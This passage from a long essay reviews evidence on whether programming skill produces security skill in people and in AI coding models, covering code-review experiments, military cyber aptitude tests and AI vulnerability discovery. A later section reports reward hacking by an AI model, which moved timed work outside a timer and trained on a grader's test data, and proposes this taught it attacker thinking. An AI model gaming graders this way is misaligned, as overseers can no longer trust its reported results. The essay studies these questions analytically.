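- Švábenský and Cermak (2018), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games*, had undergraduates learn attack and defence by building educational games for other students. The students reported that they understood the subject deeply, and the players rated the games highly.
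- *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* describes students who wrote both defensive programs and programs to attack them. The study suggests that this may help students find flaws in their own work.
- Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset*, an assignment from 2025, asks students to post observations like Schneier's in a group chat. They earn points for posting one before the midterm break and one after it.

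The Carleton assignment at least gives students practice in noticing things without a prompt, but they know that they need something to post. An employer would want to know whether they keep noticing once they stop earning points for it, which is a separate question.

Mink (2010), in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*, used a stronger design, comparing an introductory course focused on attack techniques with one focused on defence, both with theoretical and practical parts. Students from the attack course tended to do better on a test of security knowledge, but according to Mink's thesis the difference was not statistically significant. Learning to attack may have some advantage, but this study does not establish one, and it measured knowledge rather than the habit of looking for misuse.

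The most carefully developed tests have the same limitation. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes two multiple-choice tests, one for students who have finished a first security course and one for those completing a full curriculum. Both cover five core concepts that the developers regard as aspects of adversarial thinking. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory*, Poulsen, Herman and colleagues gave a revised version of the introductory test to 354 students at 29 colleges and universities and found it valid and reliable.

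A cybersecurity test can reliably measure understanding but may not show whether developers habitually look for security problems without being prompted. Test-takers already know that every question concerns security, and a prompt to consider security made a large difference in the password and code review experiments. A developer could therefore score full marks and still overlook the same problem in everyday work.

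### Is there a personality for it?

If attacker thinking were partly innate, it might be related to personality. The best evidence for such a link is the Java blindspot experiment by Oliveira and colleagues, in which people who scored higher on openness did better on the puzzles with a hidden danger. This is plausible because a curious, imaginative person may be more willing to consider that a function for setting the date could do something else.

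But the association with openness could easily have arisen by chance, because the researchers examined at least seven personal characteristics. Openness also made no significant difference when Brun and colleagues repeated the experiment in Python. A small effect remains possible, but the evidence is too weak to use in choosing whom to hire or train.

Even a real association would not show that openness helps people directly. Curious people may read more about attacks and then recognise more of them. Kelsey suspected that the mindset is a talent that people can develop but not create, but admitted that he had no data. The sign he described was enjoying breaking things enough to keep thinking about a scheme until the shower ran cold. Someone who enjoys the work that much will also practise more, so after a few years it would be hard to tell an inborn taste for it from knowledge.

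### A separate ability, or knowledge and a goal?

Much of what people call attacker thinking could be knowledge of how past attacks worked, combined with the goal of looking for misuse. The code review experiments support this explanation. Reviewers did much better when researchers asked them to look for security problems, and a sentence of instructions can change a person's goal but can hardly change an underlying ability. Knowledge of particular attacks mattered too, since reviewers found the famous SQL injection far more often than the flaw involving a negative number of holidays.

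The negative number is also the best evidence that attacker thinking takes more than a goal and technical knowledge. Most reviewers missed that flaw even though they knew the arithmetic and the researchers had told them that the code contained a vulnerability. Perhaps they lacked a certain kind of imagination, but they may simply never have learned to try zero, a negative number and an absurdly large one in every numeric field. These checks are part of the negative testing that Wysopal recommended to testers, and anyone who does them routinely would find the holiday flaw without being especially imaginative.

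On present evidence, knowledge and goals probably explain most of the difference between security specialists and developers. No study has ruled out a separate ability, because none has compared people with the same knowledge and goal.

Such a study could teach developers and security specialists the same set of attacks and check that everyone had learned them. It would then ask them all to look for ways to abuse several unfamiliar and very different systems, such as a shop's returns policy, an invented voting procedure and a small program. Paying them for each flaw they found would help to equalise motivation. If attacker thinking is a separate ability, the same people should do well on all the systems, even after the researchers adjust for general reasoning, and their scores should predict how many vulnerabilities they find in real software. If it is knowledge plus a goal, scores on the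 returns policy should only weakly predict scores on the program, and the specialists should lose most of their lead over the developers.

The habit of looking for misuse without being asked needs a separate test, in which researchers tell half the participants to look for security flaws and don't mention security to the rest. Suppose that specialists find six flaws out of ten without the instruction and developers find two, but both groups find six with it. The specialists' advantage would then be a habit, and an employer could make up for its absence by reminding developers to look, as long as they heeded the reminder. If specialists instead found eight with the instruction and developers found four, the remaining gap would have to come from knowledge or ability. To learn whether a course teaches the habit, researchers could give the same task, without mentioning security, to students several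 months after the course and to similar students who had not taken it.

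## What predicts and produces security skill: hiring, aptitude tests and training

Armed forces have to decide whom to train for computer security work before most candidates have done any. They rely heavily on tests, and comparing the scores with later results shows which kinds of knowledge and ability matter. Researchers report a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between test scores and a later outcome such as course grades. A coefficient of 0 means the test doesn't predict the outcome at all, and 1 means it predicts it perfectly.

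### A test of computer knowledge

The US military's Cyber Test, formerly called the Information and Communications Technology Literacy test, measures what recruits already know about computers. *Cyber Selection Test Research Effort for U.S. Army New Accessions* (Canali, Wind and Willford, 2017) describes a version with 29 multiple-choice questions. About 36 percent of the test covers ordinary software and setting up computers, 27 percent covers networks, and 23 percent covers security. Only 14 percent, or about four questions, covers programming and web development, so someone who had never written a program could do well.

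The test's developers regard a knowledge test as an indirect measure of interest and motivation as well as skill. They did not design theirs to find people who need no training. Recruits who know a lot about cars probably like working on them, and recruits who know what a network protocol is may have set up networks in their spare time. If such people do well in training, the reason may be their interest rather than the particular facts they know.

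*Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test for Military Enlisted Technical Training* (Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of an early version of the test, given to students starting eight Air Force and Navy courses. For 1,127 students, the correlation between test scores and final grades averaged 0.37. The general enlistment score, which combines verbal and mathematical tests, had a slightly higher correlation of 0.41.

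The two predictors overlap, because people with strong general ability tend to know more about computers too. Adding the Cyber Test to the general score raised the correlation with grades from about 0.41 to 0.46, which increased the variation in grades explained from about 17 percent to about 21 percent. This gain is small for one trainee but can be worthwhile for an organisation that selects thousands.

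In June 2014, the Air Force began letting applicants who fell up to five percentile points short of the general requirement for a cyber job qualify if they scored high enough on the Cyber Test.

Trippe, Jose and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of the Information/Communications Technology Literacy Test*, found similar results among Army soldiers training as information technology specialists or network operators. Test scores correlated with final grades at 0.41 for the specialists and 0.46 for the operators. Specialists who scored in the top fifth of the applicant range averaged a final grade of 86 percent, compared with 74 percent for those in the bottom fifth.

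The Army researchers also asked soldiers to rate one another's work on tasks such as setting up a network and troubleshooting. These ratings correlated with test scores at 0.33 among the specialists, but at only 0.15 among the network operators, which was not statistically significant. Specialists with higher scores also felt better suited to the job, which supports the idea that the test partly measures interest. But they were somewhat less inclined to re-enlist.

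The Cyber Test has not shown a benefit in every group. *Use of Technology-Enhanced Work Simulations for Cyber Assessment*, an Air Force report by Coovert, Martin and colleagues (2019), found that the test did not significantly improve on a general ability score among 112 digital network analysts. The sample was small, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

All these studies cover much more than hacking. The eight courses in the 2014 study included satellite communications and ground radio, and the Army jobs mostly involve running networks. A soldier can get top marks for configuring a network without ever finding a vulnerability, so the results are better evidence about who learns technical material quickly than about who becomes a good hacker.

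### A test without computer questions

Canali and colleagues point out that knowledge tests can overlook people who would learn quickly but have had little contact with technology. Such tests also go out of date. The Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment (CATA) avoids both problems because it has no questions about computers.

The University of Maryland developed CATA to measure 15 abilities and traits that might matter in security work. Its tasks include finding the rule behind a set of letters, imagining how a folded sheet of paper would look, and controlling a complicated system after discovering how it works. It also measures attention, reaction speed, creativity and willingness to take risks.

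CATA's designers assume that different security jobs require different abilities. According to *Cyber Aptitude Assessment* (Waage and Morris, 2015), the designers sort jobs by whether people must act immediately or can deliberate, and by whether they anticipate events or react to them. They class network defense as reacting quickly, software development as anticipating with time to deliberate, and attacking as anticipating under time pressure.

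On this account, developers and attackers both think ahead but work at different speeds. This may describe a military operation against a defended network, but it fits vulnerability discovery less well, because people who reverse engineer a program can stop, reread and experiment for as long as they like.

CATA seems suited to separating ability from prior knowledge, but public evidence that it predicts performance is scarce. Coovert and colleagues report that a Defense Department working group reviewed the university's validation study and found several flaws that affect how to interpret its results. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022), a Swedish study, compared four tests for cyber recruits, including CATA and the Cyber Test, and concluded that only the Cyber Test had publicly reported evidence of predicting performance on cyber-related tasks.

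The company that sells CATA makes much stronger claims. In its press release, *U.S. DoD Identified Elite Cyber Talent With 95%+ Accuracy Using Haystack Solutions* (My TechDecisions, 2021), it states that the test correctly classified 97 percent of the "elite" performers on an Air Force course, meaning those who averaged at least 90 percent. This figure does not show how many other trainees the test labelled as elite. Even a useless test that labelled everyone as elite would identify 100 percent of the elite performers.

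The company also claims that CATA distinguished highly skilled Air Force cyber personnel from untrained ones with 84 percent accuracy. But the skilled group had already been selected and trained, either of which could explain the difference in scores. To show that CATA predicts success, researchers would have to test people before training and see who does well afterwards. The claims also come from people with a stake in the product. Michael Bunting, a co-inventor of the test, is both a University of Maryland scientist and the company's chief technology officer, according to the university's *New Cybersecurity Aptitude Assessment Arises from Research*.

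### Does computer knowledge or general reasoning predict better?

The Swedish study compared knowledge and reasoning more directly, because its test has a separate part for each. The knowledge part covers computers in general, security, networks, operating systems, web technology and programming. The reasoning part includes mathematics, finding rules and spotting differences between pieces of code.

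Of the 62 conscripts who took the test, 30 began training as cyber soldiers and 27 finished. Among those 27, course results had a correlation of 0.61 with reasoning scores but only 0.12 with knowledge scores. These estimates are imprecise because the group was so small. The plausible range is about 0.30 to 0.80 for reasoning and about -0.27 to 0.48 for knowledge, so the true values could be much closer together.

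Measuring success by course results also favours reasoning as a predictor because, as the Swedish researchers point out, academic courses depend heavily on general intelligence. Knowledge might matter more in practical exercises or on the job. Scores on the test were moderately stable. When the 27 conscripts retook it about 15 months later, their old and new scores correlated at 0.60, so many had changed places in the ranking.

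Results from an older test suggest why people who are good at programming might also do well in security. The Air Force's Electronic Data Processing Test, modeled on IBM's Programmer Aptitude Test, consists of arithmetic problems, number series, and analogies with words and figures, and includes no programming. Coovert and colleagues found that scores on it correlated at 0.44 with the final grades of 113 trainees in the Air Force's cyber operator specialty. The correlation for a general ability score was slightly higher, at 0.51, and adding the older test to it improved the prediction only a little.

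The reasoning skills that employers once looked for in programmers therefore also help people get through cyber training, so part of any advantage developers have may come from aptitude rather than experience.

Studies of people already working in military security give conflicting results. *Predictors of Cyber Performance* (Uhl, Burbelo and colleagues, 2020) compared how well knowledge of the field, vocational interests, cognitive aptitude and personality predicted supervisors' ratings in military cyber operations. The two strongest predictors were knowledge of the field and interest in physical activities. The latter has no obvious connection to the work and may be a chance result or reflect what military supervisors value.

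Dreibelbis (2019), whose results the Swedish paper summarises, found no significant relationship between technical knowledge and superiors' ratings of 139 cybersecurity workers. The ratings correlated with problem-solving ability (0.29), conscientiousness (0.30) and an orientation towards learning (0.32). The two studies may have measured different kinds of knowledge, and people who hold the same kind of job may all know enough to do it.

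None of these studies reports a separate result for programming. Programming accounts for about four questions in the Cyber Test and is one of six topics in the knowledge part of the Swedish test. The closest substitute is the 2014 study's questionnaire about recruits' experience with computers, such as installing an operating system or setting up a network. Its average correlation with grades was only 0.19. On present evidence, general reasoning predicts course grades at least as well as computer knowledge does, but how well programming skill alone would predict them is unknown.

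### What recruiters treat as signs of ability

The Air Force has used university coursework to choose its cyber officers. Manley, Schwartz and Weissmuller (2016), in *Technical Report on Cross-Validation of AFOQT Form S for Cyberspace Operations*, report that candidates needed either a degree in a subject such as computer science or another science degree with at least 24 credit hours of relevant courses. Cyber training had no aptitude requirement beyond the minimum test scores for becoming an officer.

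Waage and Morris, both serving in the Army, proposed looking for signs of interest outside formal education. Recruiters could visit code camps, robotics competitions and makerspaces (shared workshops). Promising soldiers would then spend five days solving problems, building tools and being interviewed, and might also compete in a small capture-the-flag contest. The exercises would show how people cope with an unfamiliar system, but Waage and Morris did not test whether this process picks better candidates.

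They also describe a commercial test from the training company SANS that measures both aptitude and existing skill. In two trials, the first with fewer than 20 soldiers and the second with about 40, people with high scores tended to do well on one of the company's certification exams. This is weak evidence that the test predicts ability at work, because the outcome was another exam from the same company. Waage and Morris note that it is unclear whether such exams measure aptitude or existing skills and knowledge.

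Research on hiring in general supports a more direct test, in which candidates do part of the job. The Swedish paper cites a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter that found these tests, called work samples, to be the best single predictor of job performance. Their validity was 0.54, compared with 0.51 for both cognitive ability tests and structured interviews. An employer hiring for vulnerability discovery could give candidates a program with known flaws and see what they find.

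A work sample shows what someone can do today. It suits an employer who needs a hacker immediately, but it could mislead one who plans to train people, because it measures direct transfer and not savings, which is how much faster someone learns because of earlier experience.

### Why programming can seem unimportant among programmers

Selection makes these correlations hard to interpret. If an employer hires only people who can program, its staff will differ much less in programming ability than the general population does. Differences in their success will then come mostly from other things, such as motivation or knowledge of vulnerabilities, so programming ability will correlate only weakly with success, even if nobody could do the job without it.

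Statisticians call this range restriction. If they know how much selection has narrowed the range of scores, they can estimate what the correlation would be in the wider group:

R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among the people selected, and R is the estimated correlation among everyone who might have been considered. The ratio u is the spread of scores (their standard deviation) in the wider group divided by the spread in the selected group.

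Suppose the correlation between programming skill and success is 0.2 among the people hired, and u is 2. The top of the formula is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. The bottom is the square root of 1 − 0.04 + 0.16, or about 1.06. Dividing the two gives a corrected correlation of about 0.38. Programming skill would then account for about 14 percent of the variation in success in the wider group, compared with 4 percent among those hired.

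In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, the correlation between programming experience and secure code was also 0.2, and every participant was a developer. The correlation might have been stronger in a sample with a wider range of experience. We can't tell from the experiment how much stronger, because the right value of u depends on which group we want to compare the developers with.

Among the Swedish conscripts, scores on the general enrolment test had a correlation of only 0.22 with course results, but the army had already picked people with high scores. Scores varied 2.25 times as much among all potential conscripts as among those picked. Correcting for this difference raises the correlation to 0.45.

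For the eight courses in their 2014 study, Trippe and colleagues used a more complex version of the correction that accounts for several selection tests at once.

| Predictor of final grades | Correlation among trainees | Estimate for all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| General enlistment score | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Cyber Test | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Reasoning with abstract figures | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Electronics knowledge | 0.22 | 0.53 |
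| Questionnaire on past experience | 0.19 | 0.37 |

Correction can change which test seems better. Among 118 trainees on a revised Navy course, the Cyber Test, which measures computer knowledge, correlated more strongly with average grades than the general enlistment score did (0.46 against 0.40). After correction, the general score had the stronger correlation (0.79 against 0.69). The Navy had used other tests of general ability to choose these trainees, so they varied less in that ability, and it explained less of the variation in their grades.

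The correction requires u, which researchers often have to guess. The Swedish team knew the spread of enrolment scores but not how widely scores on the new test would vary in the whole population. Among 27 people, the test's overall correlation with course results was 0.52 without correction. The estimate rises to about 0.58 if u is 1.17, the ratio of the spread of scores among everyone who took the test to the spread among those who finished training. It rises to about 0.81 if u is 2.25.

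The formula also assumes a linear relationship, in which an extra unit of skill helps as much at the bottom of the range as at the top. Programming may work more like an entry requirement. Suppose hackers need to be able to read code and write short scripts, but further programming skill doesn't help them. Among people who meet the requirement, the correlation would be zero, and the correction would leave it at zero for any value of u, even though nobody without those basic skills could succeed.

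Studies of working programmers can therefore show whether more programming skill makes someone better at security, but not how much worse someone with none would do. Among 295 Air Force cyber officers, scores for general abilities correlated with final grades at 0.29 to 0.38. All the officers had met the coursework requirement, so these data also can't show how people without that background would have done.

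### What makes security training hard

People who run security courses report that prior knowledge helps. In *What makes Air Force cyber warfare training hard?*, Saner, Bloomfield and Campbell examined the Air Force's course for cyber operators, which 92 percent of trainees completed. Trainees with higher general scores were more likely to finish. Those with more education, higher scores on the test modelled on IBM's, or more mechanical knowledge were less likely to need remedial training.

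Remedial training is the closest measure of learning time in these studies, since someone who needs it takes longer to reach the required standard. But mechanical knowledge is a poor proxy for experience with computers, because the score combines mechanics, science, and knowledge of cars and workshops, and may reflect a general interest in how things work.

Trainees were most likely to drop out during the hardest parts of the course, which covered the Windows and Linux operating systems. Many developers already have this system knowledge, so they would probably get through these parts faster than other trainees, although Saner and colleagues did not compare the two groups.

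Bunting describes similar difficulties in *Cyber Aptitude and the Science of Intellectual Assessment*. His team interviewed 11 current and former students of US government cybersecurity training. The students' prior experience varied widely. They had to absorb too much material too quickly and practised too little, and the content didn't match what they expected to need at work.

Prior knowledge helps more in a rushed course. Someone who already understands operating systems can concentrate on the new material, while a beginner has to learn operating systems as well. With more time, the beginner might catch up. The Swedish test's designers included computer knowledge partly because they believed conscripts needed some to keep up with fast-paced training. The correlation between knowledge and grades therefore depends on how people are taught as well as on how useful the knowledge is.

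Bunting proposed CATA, an aptitude test, as a solution to students' uneven preparation. It could help instructors choose beginners who learn quickly, but it can't remove differences in what students already know. A knowledge test would be more useful for deciding which students can skip the introduction to Linux and which need extra lessons before the course begins.

Grades also measure how well people learned the material, not whether they use it later. Many teams in the Build It, Break It, Fix It contests left out defences that their course had covered, so a final exam can make training look more successful than it is. None of the military studies checked whether trainees later found more vulnerabilities or wrote safer programs.

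### How much time does a developer save?

None of these studies compared how long developers and other people took to reach the same standard, so none measured savings, the share of security training that earlier skill makes unnecessary. The 60 percent figure in the first section was an invented example, and there is no measured figure to replace it.

Military courses are poorly suited to providing one because their timetable is fixed. A developer who masters the material in half the time still graduates on the same day as a beginner. The developer may get a higher grade, but nobody can convert a difference in grades into hours without knowing how quickly grades improve with further study.

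To measure how much learning time prior experience saves, a study would need to let people progress at their own pace and record the hours each person took to reach a fixed standard, such as finding a certain number of vulnerabilities in unfamiliar programs. It would also need to measure general reasoning at the start, to separate the effect of aptitude from that of experience.

Suppose developers take an average of 500 hours to reach the standard and other trainees take 800. The apparent savings are 300 of 800 hours, or 37.5 percent. But if trainees with the same reasoning scores as the developers take only 650 hours, the savings fall to 150 of 650 hours, or 23 percent. The remaining difference could still reflect other factors, such as a greater interest in computers, which is hard to separate from experience because interested people seek out experience.

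The evidence suggests that developers would save some time in training. They already know much of the material that trainees found hardest, and people who needed less remedial training tended to have better reasoning scores and more technical knowledge. Developers would probably save the most time at the beginning, when trainees learn how systems work, and less when trainees learn about vulnerabilities and practise searching for them.

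## Does the human evidence apply to AI systems that can code?

Since good developers are often poor at security, it is tempting to expect the same of AI systems that are good at programming. The argument has four steps:

1. Skilled developers often lack security skill.
2. Something causes this.
3. The same cause operates in AI systems.
4. So the ability to write code will not by itself make an AI system a capable hacker.

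The studies of developers support the first step, at least for noticing vulnerabilities without being prompted, and hardly anyone would dispute the second. So the conclusion depends on the third step, which no study of people can establish. Suppose developers find few vulnerabilities only because their employers keep them busy with new features. The first two steps would then be true, but we could infer nothing from them about a system that can do both jobs at once.

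Several causes probably act together, which makes the third step harder to judge. If any one of them is enough to stop a good programmer from becoming a hacker, an AI system that can code could become one only if none of them applied to it. If they matter only in combination, the absence of one or two might be enough. In the code review experiments, reviewers did much better once someone asked them to look for security problems, which suggests that removing a single cause can help a lot.

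### Three meanings of "automatically"

Companies train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which includes a lot of program code. Later stages train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The claim that hacking ability arises "automatically" can mean three things, depending on what the training contained.

In the strongest form of transfer, a model would learn to hack without any security material in its training. The closest human comparison is people who worked out a kind of attack before much had been written about it. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek recalls the scramble in the 1990s to build the first exploits for stack overflows, in which overlong input overwrites the memory that controls what a program does next. People huddled around terminals at conferences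 and explained the details of compiled code to one another. Their knowledge of systems helped them a great deal, but they still started from a recently disclosed vulnerability.

A model of this kind would be hard to build. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing a capability once a model has it is extremely hard, so developers would have to remove the security material before training. Unwanted passages also often appear in otherwise harmless documents. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering documents about biological threats out of the training data prevented a model from acquiring that knowledge.

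Hazardous knowledge is harder to separate from harmless knowledge in security than in biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tests a method that puts a special marker in front of hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them. The biology version used general encyclopedia text to preserve the model's other knowledge. The security version also used about 4,200 unmarked documents on security, because the model would otherwise tend to refuse harmless questions.

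Filtering may also be less effective for security because a program's vulnerabilities follow from its code and the system it runs on, whereas facts about a pathogen have to come from observation. A model that understood the code and the system well enough could in principle work out an attack without having read about one. The biology experiments don't test this possibility.

In the second sense, the training text includes public writing about security, but the company adds no training aimed at security skills. This is closest to what AI companies claim. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its hacking skills. In its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it did not specifically train the model for security tasks. The human comparison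 would be a developer who has read widely about vulnerabilities but never worked in security. The contest teams that had just taken an online security course come closest, but a few weeks of lectures cover far less than the security writing on the public internet.

In the third sense, a model that codes well needs only a little targeted security training to become a good hacker. The human comparison is a developer who retrains, and the right measure is savings. Tests of finished models, however, usually measure direct transfer. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model under Meta's risk framework, describes tests on hacking challenges but acknowledges that a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning, which means further training to bring out offensive skills. Without that step, a model could score low even if its coding skill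 would greatly reduce the security training it needs.

### Exposure to vulnerabilities

Developers see few vulnerabilities in their ordinary work. In interviews by Votipka and colleagues, hackers and testers differed mainly in the variety of vulnerabilities they had encountered. This lack of exposure is mostly not a problem for language models. Ptacek writes that a leading model's training has already taught it all the documented types of flaw that exploits build on, and given it detailed knowledge of how large programs fit together. Nebelwelt's *In the last 3-4 months, AI models have made an immense jump* likewise attributes the skill of AI agents, models that use tools and work through many steps, to countless contest write-ups, research papers and conference talks.

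One vulnerability that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, illustrates what such knowledge can contribute. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can report which ranges of data have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range made sense, but not its start. If an attacker chose a start about two billion positions away from the real data, the arithmetic overflowed, and the program treated the same number as both below one limit and above another. It then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

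An unchecked input, an overflow and a reference to something that no longer exists are all textbook flaws, and the unchecked input is much like the missing check in the holiday program. But the combination had gone unnoticed for 27 years, so the model can't have copied it from a report. It had to apply familiar ideas to an unfamiliar program, which developers in the experiments often failed to do.

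Much of what top hackers do has never been written down, which limits what a model can learn from published text. Ptacek quotes an objection from the best vulnerability researcher he knows, who expects AI agents to find new vulnerabilities everywhere but thinks they will be variations on well-documented themes. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) offers a possible counterexample. GPT-5.2 solved the hardest challenge in Heelan's experiments with an approach that was new to him and that he could not find described online. He suspects that some professionals already know it, but the model apparently had no published account to follow.

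*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that exposure also does harm, because a model trained on public code reproduces its insecurity. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, also points to the large amount of poorly written code in the training data. This is the most direct claim by researchers that a human weakness carries over to AI, but it concerns how models write code. The same training text contains both faulty programs and explanations of their faults, so a model could produce a vulnerability in one setting and recognise it in another.

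### Being asked to look

Many developers overlook vulnerabilities because nobody has asked them to look for any. A one-sentence prompt is enough to make an AI system look. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program's source code and an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Ptacek similarly thinks a leading model already understands how small details of a web framework can combine into an attack, and that someone only has to ask it whether an anonymous visitor could run code on the server.

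An AI system that checks for vulnerabilities only when asked can write insecure programs without being any worse at attacking programs. Someone who wants a registration page may never mention security, but anyone who wants to use the system for hacking will ask it to look for vulnerabilities.

Telling people to look for a vulnerability is not always enough for them to find it. Most reviewers who missed the negative number of holidays still missed it after the researchers told them the code contained a vulnerability. For a model, a procedure can partly solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. They then started separate copies of the model on different files, beginning with the highest-rated, and had a final copy check whether each reported vulnerability was real and important. This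 procedure provides some of the direction that human specialists learn through practice, although the ratings still depend on the model's judgement.

### Time to specialise

People specialise because they can't learn everything. Ptacek gives the example of expert exploit developers, who used to study how font libraries arrange their data in memory because web browsers load fonts from strangers, and a weakness in the library could help an attacker take over the browser. An ordinary developer has no reason to spend months on this. Even the specialists concentrated on valuable targets and left many printers, routers and hospital systems almost unexamined.

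A language model doesn't face this choice in the same way. Training on font code doesn't stop it from learning about databases, and the company that trained it can run many copies at once. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost Anthropic less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws besides the crash. Each run may be less skilled than a human expert's search, but nobody has to decide whether the target is worth a year of an expert's time.

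Companies have to decide what to train a model for, and to some extent they can improve its coding without improving its hacking as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coking* reported that Anthropic tried to reduce some of the model's security skills during training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its security ability similar to its predecessor's, although its coding had improved considerably. People tend to develop one skill without the other because their time is limited, whereas this model's skills diverged after Anthropic tried to separate them.

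### Practice with feedback

Hackers read about attacks, but they also try them out in contests and on real systems, see what fails and try again. A model gets comparable practice only if its training includes it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the score often depends on whether the finished program passes a set of tests.

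*AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development, states that the training environments that teach a model to code and browse the web on its own also make it a good hacker. The scenario doesn't demonstrate this, but the tasks overlap. An agent that repairs an unfamiliar program has to find the relevant code, guess what is wrong, run the program and revise its guess. Hackers do much the same during exploration. Coding tasks offer less practice in building exploits, because an agent can fix a crash without working out how to use it to take control of a computer.

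If feedback on attacks matters, a model without targeted training should be better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 5 seems to fit this pattern, as Anthropic reports that it is substantially worse at exploitation than Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the weakness partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid security training. But Mythos Preview was already strong at exploitation, and Carlini and colleagues say it wasn't explicitly trained for that either. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could also come from differences in size or general ability, so it is weak evidence that models need separate practice at exploitation.

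An agent can also get feedback while it works. Heelan argues that AI systems can search for exploits on an industrial scale only if they have an environment to operate in, suitable tools and no need for human help. Such an agent can try an attack, see that it failed and change it. This feedback guides the current search but doesn't change the model. Unlike human hackers, who keep what they learn, the model starts the next job with the same skills unless someone saves the lessons or trains it on them.

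Feedback is also clearer for some vulnerabilities than others. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because automatic tools can confirm them reliably. Such tools would not flag the web shop displaying a stranger's invoice, because the program runs normally. An agent would have to work out who should be allowed to see the invoice, as human testers do. The difficulty humans have with business rules may therefore apply to AI systems more than the difficulty they have with memory errors.

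### Attacker thinking and flawed grading

An AI system trained to complete tasks as intended might lack the habit of asking how someone could misuse a system, but its training might also encourage that habit by accident. In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, the machine learning researcher uberdavid proposes that this happened with Mythos Preview, but calls the explanation informed speculation and notes that Anthropic has not confirmed how it trained the model.

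The proposed mechanism starts with a loophole in a grading program, which lets a model get a high score without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour led to the score. Over many tasks, the model might learn a general method of working out what the designers assumed and finding a way to violate it. A hacker uses the same method when editing the invoice number in a web address.

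In one of uberdavid's examples, which comes from Anthropic's own account of the model, a task measured how fast the model's code ran, but the timer didn't cover one of the functions. The model moved all the relevant work into that function, so the timer measured only a quick lookup. In another example, the model found the data that the grader would use for testing and trained its forecasting program on them. A third example, in which the model kept rerunning the same code to try to get a lucky measurement, is less convincing because that takes little insight into the system.

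Schneier's *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) had earlier suggested a simpler reason to expect such behaviour. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. Schneier argued that an AI system might find the same trick on its own, because it would not understand the limits that people take for granted. On this view, an AI system would find loopholes even if it had never been rewarded for exploiting them.

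The examples show that Mythos Preview exploited loopholes, but not that doing so made it a better hacker. A model that understands complicated systems well will be good at finding both grading loopholes and vulnerabilities, even if neither skill improves the other. The model may also learn only the weaknesses of particular graders, much as people's learning was narrow in Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments. The hypothesis may not be needed, since attacker thinking in people could be mostly knowledge of attacks combined with the goal of finding a way in. A model can get the knowledge from its training text and the goal from an instruction.

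Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, leaving known loopholes in the grading for one copy and closing them for the other. Once both copies wrote ordinary code equally well, the researchers would have them search unfamiliar programs for vulnerabilities. If the copy trained with loopholes found more, the flawed grading would be a likely reason. If both did equally well, the improvement would probably have come from coding practice.

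### Knowledge that goes unused

The best argument for keeping the analogy is that AI systems, like people, can answer questions about secure coding correctly and still write insecure code. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 6,382 such questions and then had them write programs. The models answered most questions correctly, but the share of programs that both worked and resisted attack was lower than the share of correct answers by 47.9 percentage points for short functions and 72.9 for web applications.

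These numbers overstate how much security knowledge goes unused, because programs that don't work also widen the gap. With the basic instructions, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced a working application in 52.6 percent of the web tasks and one that was also secure in 34.2 percent. About 47 percent of attempts therefore did not work, and 18 percent worked but were insecure. Most of this model's failures don't show whether it applied what it knew about security.

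The individual errors match the human evidence more closely. One model could explain that a web page must neutralise text entered by users, yet it wrote a page that displayed such text unchanged, which allows cross-site scripting. In another task it checked the wrong property of the text, testing for a standard character encoding when the danger came from line breaks, which that encoding permits. Contest teams made the same kind of mistake when they protected each entry in a log but not the order of the entries.

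*Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar split in older models such as GPT-4o. They recognised 70 of 89 vulnerabilities when asked to review their own code, but explicitly asking them to write secure code reduced the share of vulnerable programs by only about 4 percentage points. The proposed explanation is that most C code on the internet lacks certain checks when it reserves memory, so the models learned to leave them out. The LISP experiments found a similar split between evaluating code and writing it.

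The weak effect of prompts may not hold for newer models. Patir and colleagues found that a security prompt raised the share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's functions that were both working and secure from 60.5 to 72.3 percent. The newest models also make fewer such errors to begin with. In *SPLASH* (2026), only 6 to 8 percent of their working programs were insecure, although the rate was about a third when they worked as agents.

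All these results concern writing code. They make it plausible that a model could be both a skilled hacker and a careless programmer, so insecure code from a model is poor evidence that it can't find vulnerabilities. The equivalent in hacking would be a model that can explain an attack but can't carry it out. This is possible because exploitation requires steps that reading and reviewing code don't involve, but failures at secure coding don't show that a model has this limitation.

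### Human evidence for the opposite conclusion

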